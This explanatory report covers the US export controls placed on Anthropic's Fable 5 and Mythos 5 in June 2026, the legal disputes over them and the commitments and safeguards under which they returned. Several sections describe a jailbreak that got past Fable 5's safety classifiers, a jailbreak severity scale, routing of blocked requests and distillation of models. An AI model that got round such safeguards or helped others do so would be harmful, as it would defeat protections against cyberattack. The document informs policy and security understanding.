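# The conditions governments set when they delay the release of an advanced AI model

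## How a government holds back an AI model and what it can ask in return

A release condition is something a developer must do or accept before a government lets it release an AI model, or in return for that permission. Regulators in other fields have long set similar conditions. Drug regulators approve some medicines if the maker promises to run a further trial, and competition authorities clear some mergers if the companies promise to sell part of the business. The practice is recent for AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and lifted them eighteen days later after the company agreed to certain commitments. The same month, US officials asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6. Both companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models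 at or near the limit of current capability.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A trained AI model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in a very large file. A developer can keep that file private or publish it, and this choice largely determines what a government can do later.

Anthropic keeps its weights and sells access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the ways customers can reach a model such as Claude Fable 5: the chat service Claude.ai, a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer the model to their own business customers. In each case, the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. A model offered this way is called a hosted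 model.

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can quickly cut off access. Anthropic did so on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A developer can exclude a group of users only if it can identify them.

Conditions on an open-weight model have to take effect before the developer publishes the weights. On 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download them. A government can still forbid a developer to keep distributing the weights, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also run the model without the filters a hosting company would add.

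Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo everything either. A group of users can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. They keep anything they extracted before the withdrawal.

### Four ways to delay a release

Governments have four main means of delaying a model:

- Statutory approval: a law forbids release until an agency has examined the product and given its consent, as happens with new drugs and aircraft.
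- An export licence: an agency decides that giving foreigners access to the model requires a licence, which it can then refuse or grant on terms.
- A data protection order: a privacy regulator tells a company to stop processing people's personal data, as Italy's regulator told OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT.
- An informal request: officials ask for a later or smaller launch, and the company agrees.

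No statute in the United States requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a new model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe what such a law might look like. An agency could control any of three points: the training of a model, the publication of its weights, or access through a programming interface. They cite three precedents. The aviation regulator certifies a design and then its manufacture, the drug regulator follows a product from early research to monitoring after sale, and the nuclear regulator requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. They doubt that an existing agency could assume this role without a new law, because under the major questions doctrine American courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political weight. They are less worried about free speech, since they think the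 First Amendment probably does not protect weights, than about ordinary rule-making, which may move too slowly for AI.

The current administration has declined to take the statutory route. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Congress could still go further. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, presents a choice between continued voluntary engagement and federal requirements for testing before release.

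That left export control as the only formal power that American officials used in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. It needs no public rule-making and can take effect at once. BIS had sent such letters before, including to the chip maker Nvidia over sales to China. But according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

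Whether the law reaches that far is disputed. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The rule applies only if there is a "release", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a strong case that a conversation with a hosted model is not one, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government would most likely reply that if users can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, which is called distillation, then giving them access comes close to handing over the model. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can, with difficulty,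 work back from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs.

Anthropic negotiated instead of taking the question to court, and HSF Kramer suggests to other companies that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. A government can therefore obtain conditions even when the reach of its legal power is uncertain, provided the company would rather settle than wait for a judge.

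An informal request has no legal force of its own. Under the voluntary review, a developer could apparently release its model over the government's objections. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes this point but adds that developers know they might face legal and financial retaliation. HSF Kramer similarly concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the review. When the firm wrote in late June 2026, the government had used that power against a model only once, though one use may be enough to make other developers careful. The result is called de facto licensing, in which companies wait for official consent that no law requires.

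### Who can stop a release

Of the three specialist bodies that come up most often in the AI cases, only BIS can stop a release, and its power extends only to exports.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of that year's events happened under the older name. Its duties, as described on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but they do not include blocking models.

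The UK AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, does similar work on a budget of £66 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' consent. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" and said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

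The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed in July 2026 a British regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in British policy, including statutory access to models, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for what it calls irreversible release.

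### Five kinds of condition

Governments have asked AI developers for five kinds of thing.

The most direct thing a government can ask for is an added safeguard. Before Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its protections, and the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model. The classifier also increases the number of harmless requests that get blocked during ordinary coding work.

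A government can also limit who may use the model. In late June 2026 the US government approved a set of US organisations to use Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while other customers waited. The request to OpenAI also called for a first release to a small group of approved organisations. Organisations that may use a model before the public, or instead of it, are usually called trusted partners. Under the executive order of 2 June, the developer and the government are to choose these partners together.

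Early government access and testing come before any of this. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The executive order goes a little further, providing for access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. Testers may want more than the model itself, and Anthropic has promised to give the government access to its safeguards as well, so that officials can try to break them.

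Monitoring and reporting conditions apply once people are using the model. In the June settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to disclose malicious activity involving either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic says more specifically that it will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.

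Lastly, a government can ask for promises about future models. The June commitments included working with the government on release protocols for models that Anthropic had not yet launched. A classifier or a list of approved users addresses a concern about the model the government is holding back, but with a promise about later models, the government uses that model's release to gain influence over other models. Promises of early access or reporting also belong in this category if they concern later models.

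### Conditions that end at launch and conditions that continue

A requirement for thirty days of government testing ends before the model goes on sale, and the developer can no longer breach it after that. A duty to report misuse only begins to matter once the model is on sale, and it lasts until officials end the duty or the developer withdraws the model. A restricted user list falls between the two, lasting until officials widen or drop it.

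Safeguards are harder to categorize because they may need work after launch as well as before it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects to keep updating its classifiers as people find new techniques. A safeguard that satisfied the testers in June may therefore be inadequate by the autumn, even if no one has broken a promise. The wording of a condition needs to make clear whether the developer owes a particular classifier or a lasting level of protection.

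The government also has more leverage before release than after it. While a model is off the market, the developer loses money and customers each day, which is reason enough to comply. After release, the government has to rely on inspection and on some penalty that it is prepared to use. It can still threaten to have a hosted model switched off again, but that threat is largely empty if the weights have been published.

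### Four questions to ask of every case

Conditions as different as a drug trial, the sale of a supermarket chain and a cyber classifier become easier to compare if one asks the same things of each:

1. What does the developer or company owe?
2. In what legal form does it owe it?
3. Who checks?
4. What happens on a breach?

The main thing to look for in a condition is whether it is precise enough for an outsider to check. An outsider can tell whether a company has delivered a model to a laboratory 30 days early, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company has been proactive in detecting risks.

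The legal form of a condition ranges from a duty in a statute or licence, to an undertaking (a formal promise to a court or regulator whose breach carries legal consequences), to a voluntary agreement or a pledge on a company's website. The form often decides the fourth question too, since a court can enforce an undertaking but can rarely enforce a pledge in a blog post.

The checker may be a public agency, an outside expert or the company itself. Its independence matters as much as its skill, and CAISI's independence has become less clear. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more influence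 and perhaps more money. By then, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had not explained how it would monitor a voluntary safety pact that President Trump had asked AI companies to adopt in September.

A company that breaches its conditions may be fined, lose its approval or face no penalty at all. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company fails to meet its obligations or if circumstances change. Anthropic could therefore honour every commitment and still lose permission to offer the models abroad.

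## Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the order of June 2026 and the terms of their return

Anthropic was already limiting access to its most capable model when the government stepped in. In April 2026 it gave Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack, to twelve American technology and finance companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems before hackers had equally powerful tools. Anthropic kept adding members, and *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts the total at about 200 firms by early June.

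Anthropic lost some trust in Washington because of this growth. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, while a source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew the access without any such threat. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before the next launch.

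### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

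Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those made by Anthropic's competitors.

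Accounts of the next day conflict. According to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the jailbreak and refused to fix it. A source close to the company, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, denied that it had refused and said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

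Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By ten that night the company had taken both models offline for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

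Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Newstimes about the same letter, reports instead that he gave no reason for the restrictions and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. In both accounts, he named a type of danger but cited no incident. Anthropic complained about this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, adding that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

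### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and officials at the Commerce Department, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

The sticking point seems to have been officials' reported demand for guardrails on Fable 5 that no one could bypass. Many AI security experts share Anthropic's view that no developer can currently build such guardrails. Insisting on them would have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely. Holding every developer to the same standard would have stopped frontier releases altogether, which was Anthropic's main public objection to the order.

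By Thursday 18 June the two sides were working on something more modest, a deal to restore both models and create a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Amodei took a hands-off role, and Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials instead. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction.

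### Annex A: a list of approved users

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that he had decided Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in the attached Annex A, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

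Annex A sets a condition on who may use a model. It solved the practical problem that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic could easily check whether a customer was on a list. The foreign staff of an approved organisation no longer needed separate permission.

The list also gave officials wide discretion. Lutnick could change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and he gave no criteria for choosing its members in the passages reporters quoted. Critics called the selection unfair and opaque. Glasswing members outside the United States remained cut off, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

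Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Officials could decide who used it, but Fable 5 was meant for anyone to buy, so its return depended on its safeguards. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He also noted, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps Anthropic had taken to satisfy the government on Mythos 5.

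### The terms of 30 June

Lutnick's third letter, on Tuesday 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, though he kept the right to reimpose it. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale around the world the next day. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the letter, in which Lutnick named three commitments by the company. Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day. Press reports have tended to run these together with the changes Anthropic made before the models returned, but they are separate things:

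| Subject | Lutnick's letter of 30 June | Anthropic's post of 30 June | Before the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Detect and address security risks proactively | Share new safeguards so that officials can test them | Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested it |
| Reporting | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns; share threat reports ahead of publication | No known term |
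| Future models | Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security | Anthropic made a similar promise about protocols by 26 June |
| Research | No known term | Set up dedicated teams; provide computing power and expertise | No known term |
| Industry standards | No known term | Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with other companies |

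Anthropic described its four commitments as a mixture of work it was already doing and new proposals, not as conditions for the models' return. They are more detailed than Lutnick's three, and in places narrower. Lutnick's reporting duty covers any malicious activity, whereas Anthropic promised to report jailbreaks and misuse patterns that are "significant", without saying who decides. Its promise of early access also leaves open who judges whether a model "materially" advances the frontier.

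Other items on Anthropic's list are specific enough that at least the officials involved can check them. The company said its technical staff would work beside government evaluators during testing, and that it would take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order of 2 June set up. But it gave no figure for the computing power and no dates for the new teams.

Access to Mythos 5 also remained restricted after the legal requirement ended. After the letter of 30 June, no licence requirement applied to either model, so Annex A no longer had any legal effect. But Anthropic's post of the same day announced access to Mythos 5 only for the US organisations that officials had approved on 26 June, and the company said it was still coordinating with the government on admitting the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

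### The new classifier

Anthropic's most tangible change was to Fable 5's classifiers. After the model's return, Anthropic published the categories they use. The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as help with ransomware. They also block legitimate security work that looks the same as an attack, such as testing a client's defences by trying to break in. They let through much of the lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and should allow ordinary debugging.

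No classifier can draw these lines exactly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the behaviour that Amazon's researchers reached was a borderline case of low-risk defensive work that the classifiers were set to block as a precaution.

Anthropic trained the new classifier with the government during the talks. The company says that in the few cases where the reported technique still gets through, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The success rate of more than 99% applies only to that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist others. Anthropic was also partly guessing at the target, since a source at the company told Reuters that the classifier blocks a technique Anthropic *believes* the government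 regarded as the jailbreak.

The new classifier wrongly blocks more of customers' requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. When Fable 5 blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, so a blocked user may still get much the same answer. This suggests that the classifier did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

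CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only public source for this verdict. Because the verdict covers both the old and new safeguards, it is not evidence that the classifier improved much. If anything, it supports Anthropic's argument that the original protections were adequate, although strong safeguards can still leave more risk than a government will accept.

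### A scale for jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four points:

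- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

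Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, because it adds little risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made the same argument against the order on 12 June, and on the company's account of the Amazon finding, the scale would place that finding at or near the bottom. But as rival models improve, including open-weight ones, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower even though the model has not become any safer.

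The draft guides developers more than governments. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, and it has opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit what they find. The draft does not set a level at which officials would be entitled to take a model off the market, which was the question at issue in June.

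### The argument over the order

An administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and officials said that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. According to Fox Business' sources, officials had also told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the June executive order. Another official gave Axios a different reason, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This official said the government had asked for a pause before the release and wanted the model locked down for some weeks while it strengthened its own defences. Anthropic, however, says officials had explicitly approved the launch.

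Anthropic replied mainly by running tests. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

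Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about the bypass, because a method that yields harmless results in one set of examples could yield worse ones elsewhere, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. The claim about five other companies would settle the matter in the government's favour if it were true, but Fox Business reported no evidence for it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's praise for the original safeguards or with Anthropic's statement that no one had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

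Many security specialists sided with the company. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening. More people then signed, and SC Media counted 126 during the week of 15 June. The signatories included executives from Adobe, Zoom and the security firm Sophos.

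The signatories called models of the Mythos class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so withdrawing Fable 5 would take a tool away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They did not object to regulation as such, but asked for rules based on scientific evidence and made through a democratic process, and for restrictions no wider than public safety requires. They also wanted transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026); the deadline in this case had been 90 minutes.

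Even some people who disliked the order criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found the letter's claims contradictory and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing admitted so few of them.

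Some outside observers thought the government's concern was legitimate. In AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued that if people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the model might pose national security risks large enough to justify intervention in any other technology. The evidence that has come out since does not show that the safeguards were easy to get past.

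The strongest objections are to the procedure, and they came from people who want governments to have this kind of power. Transformer says that truly dangerous models probably need official oversight, but criticises the order as arbitrary, imposed after launch and based on no agreed threshold. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. An 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) to the Commerce Department called the order a significant new use of export control powers, with consequences for American AI well beyond one model.

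### Evidence for and against a political motive

The administration and Anthropic had quarrelled for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of frightening the public to win regulation that suited it. In March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of its models, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days after the June order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved his department had been right to expel the company, Fortune (2026) reported. One official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us", and the administration held it against the company that it had enlisted an expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat".

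Sacks denied that the earlier disputes played any part, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was unrelated. Such denials prove little on their own, but other facts support them. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with an interest in its success. Before Fable 5 launched, the security agencies were already concerned about who had access to Mythos. The White House had taken the lead in improving relations after the Pentagon dispute. In late June, officials also asked OpenAI, a company on much better terms with the president, to restrict its new model.

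It is harder to tell how much the suspicion of Chinese access contributed to the order. Albergotti's source called it part of the reason, and it fits Lutnick's language about foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic says the White House did not raise it when the two sides discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

On this evidence, the order seems unlikely to have been purely political. The security report was real but modest, and distrust of Anthropic probably affected how little time officials allowed, how broad a restriction they chose and how they interpreted the company's first reaction. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the matter might come down to an "attitude fix".

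## Anthropic's commitments after launch: legal force and conduct since

After Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, Anthropic's commitments to the government depended on one sentence at the end of Lutnick's letter of 30 June. He reserved the right to reconsider the withdrawal of the licence requirement, and to bring it back, "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the sentence in full. The firm represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, so it had a side in the dispute, but its reading of the clause is straightforward.

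### The reservation clause

Lutnick had reserved a similar right on 26 June, when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes that version, which let him adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. Four days later he added a breach of the commitments as a second reason for changing them. This is the closest the commitments come to having legal force, because it connects them to a penalty. It probably gave Commerce little new power, though, because a broken promise would count as a change of circumstances anyway, and BIS could always send a new is-informed letter on the same grounds as the first.

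According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the requirement back and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments have no known end date, and their detailed terms are unpublished. The only public descriptions are Lutnick's three short phrases and Anthropic's longer list.

As far as outsiders can tell, the commitments are not legally enforceable. Commerce could not sue Anthropic for sending a threat report late, for example. The criminal and civil penalties in the first letter were for exporting without a licence, and no licence requirement has applied since 30 June. The only known sanction for a breach is therefore to reimpose that requirement. Officials could soften it, as they did in June with a list of approved users, but even a softened requirement would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the breach.

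The letter gives customers no protection. Spencer Fane advises them to add protections to their contracts, such as a duty on the AI company to tell them if BIS threatens an order, and a rule on who pays if new safeguards make a model less useful. It also notes that an 18-day shutdown is longer than the outages for which customers usually get a credit, but shorter than those that let them cancel.

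The commitments are thus about as strong as the threat to reimpose the licence requirement, which many lawyers doubt Commerce had the power to impose.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter cited two sources of authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, describes both.

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
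- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Section 744.22 applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign national in the world. Harvard Law Review's essay calls the choice of provision odd for this reason, and adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the two models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for everyone abroad.

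Commerce's normal practice is much narrower. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department's is-informed letters to the chip industry concern sales to particular customers in China, and public restrictions on the same customers often follow.

Four members of the House of Representatives told Lutnick in a letter that Section 4817 requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, why it thought it could skip these steps. The order arrived by private letter three days after the models' launch, so prior public notice seems unlikely.

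The models may also not count as "technology" under the regulations, which define it as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A file of model weights might fit that definition, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify the items they were required for. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule issued under President Biden covered only weights, and Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

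### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order relied on the theories that giving a user abroad access to the model would send it out of the country, and that giving access to a foreign national in the United States would be a deemed export. Both theories require something to pass to the user, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer.

BIS had addressed a very similar question in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June.

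The deemed-export rule's exclusion of compiled programs supports the same conclusion. A foreign engineer in California can receive a copy of a compiled program without anyone having exported its source code, and Fable 5's users get less, since they never receive a copy.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the Harvard essay cites, regards model weights as the actual technology, so showing them to one of Anthropic's foreign employees probably counts as a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the foreign employees who work directly with the weights. They were among the first people Lutnick exempted, for Mythos 5, on 26 June.

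Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt rather than create a new power. If the bill passes, it would remove much of the objection to controlling hosted models, although Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

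### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's strongest argument is probably that distillation can give a laboratory much of a model's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, since it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models.

BIS has said that potential access is not a release, which counts against this argument, but Commerce could reply that distillation is already happening, so the risk is more than theoretical. That reply would justify limits on bulk querying or on users linked to particular countries, but it is much harder to apply to a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract.

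Rozenshtein has suggested an alternative, that individual answers might themselves be technology if they contain information needed to develop something on the control list. An answer plainly reaches the user, so this would avoid the dispute over release. Commerce would then have to identify the controlled items that the answers help to build, which it did not do in June, and explain how it can license answers that the model has not yet written.

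Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, that BIS was targeting the dangerous output of these two models and did not mean to claim control over AI models in general. It also suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS would publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category of its list, and state the technical thresholds that concern it. All developers would then know whether their models were covered. This would partly answer the complaint that Anthropic had been singled out, but it would not settle whether access is an export.

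The Treasury's sanctions powers could not easily substitute. Some of its Russia sanctions already cover cloud services, but the underlying statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

Commerce would probably have had trouble defending the entire June order. An order limited to users in China and Russia, or to people copying a model in bulk, would have stood a better chance. Anthropic has to take the possibility of such an order seriously when it decides how carefully to keep its promises.

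### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The American company had built its legal software around Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and said the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

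Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports this outcome, citing the legal newspaper Law360. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

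No court has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so BIS can use the same theory again, and the next customer to object would have to start from the beginning. That challenge could easily end without a ruling too, because an order that lasts a few weeks can end before a judge reaches the main question.

### Questions from Congress

The House letter, dated 18 June, came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), they demanded to know why the government had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same treatment.

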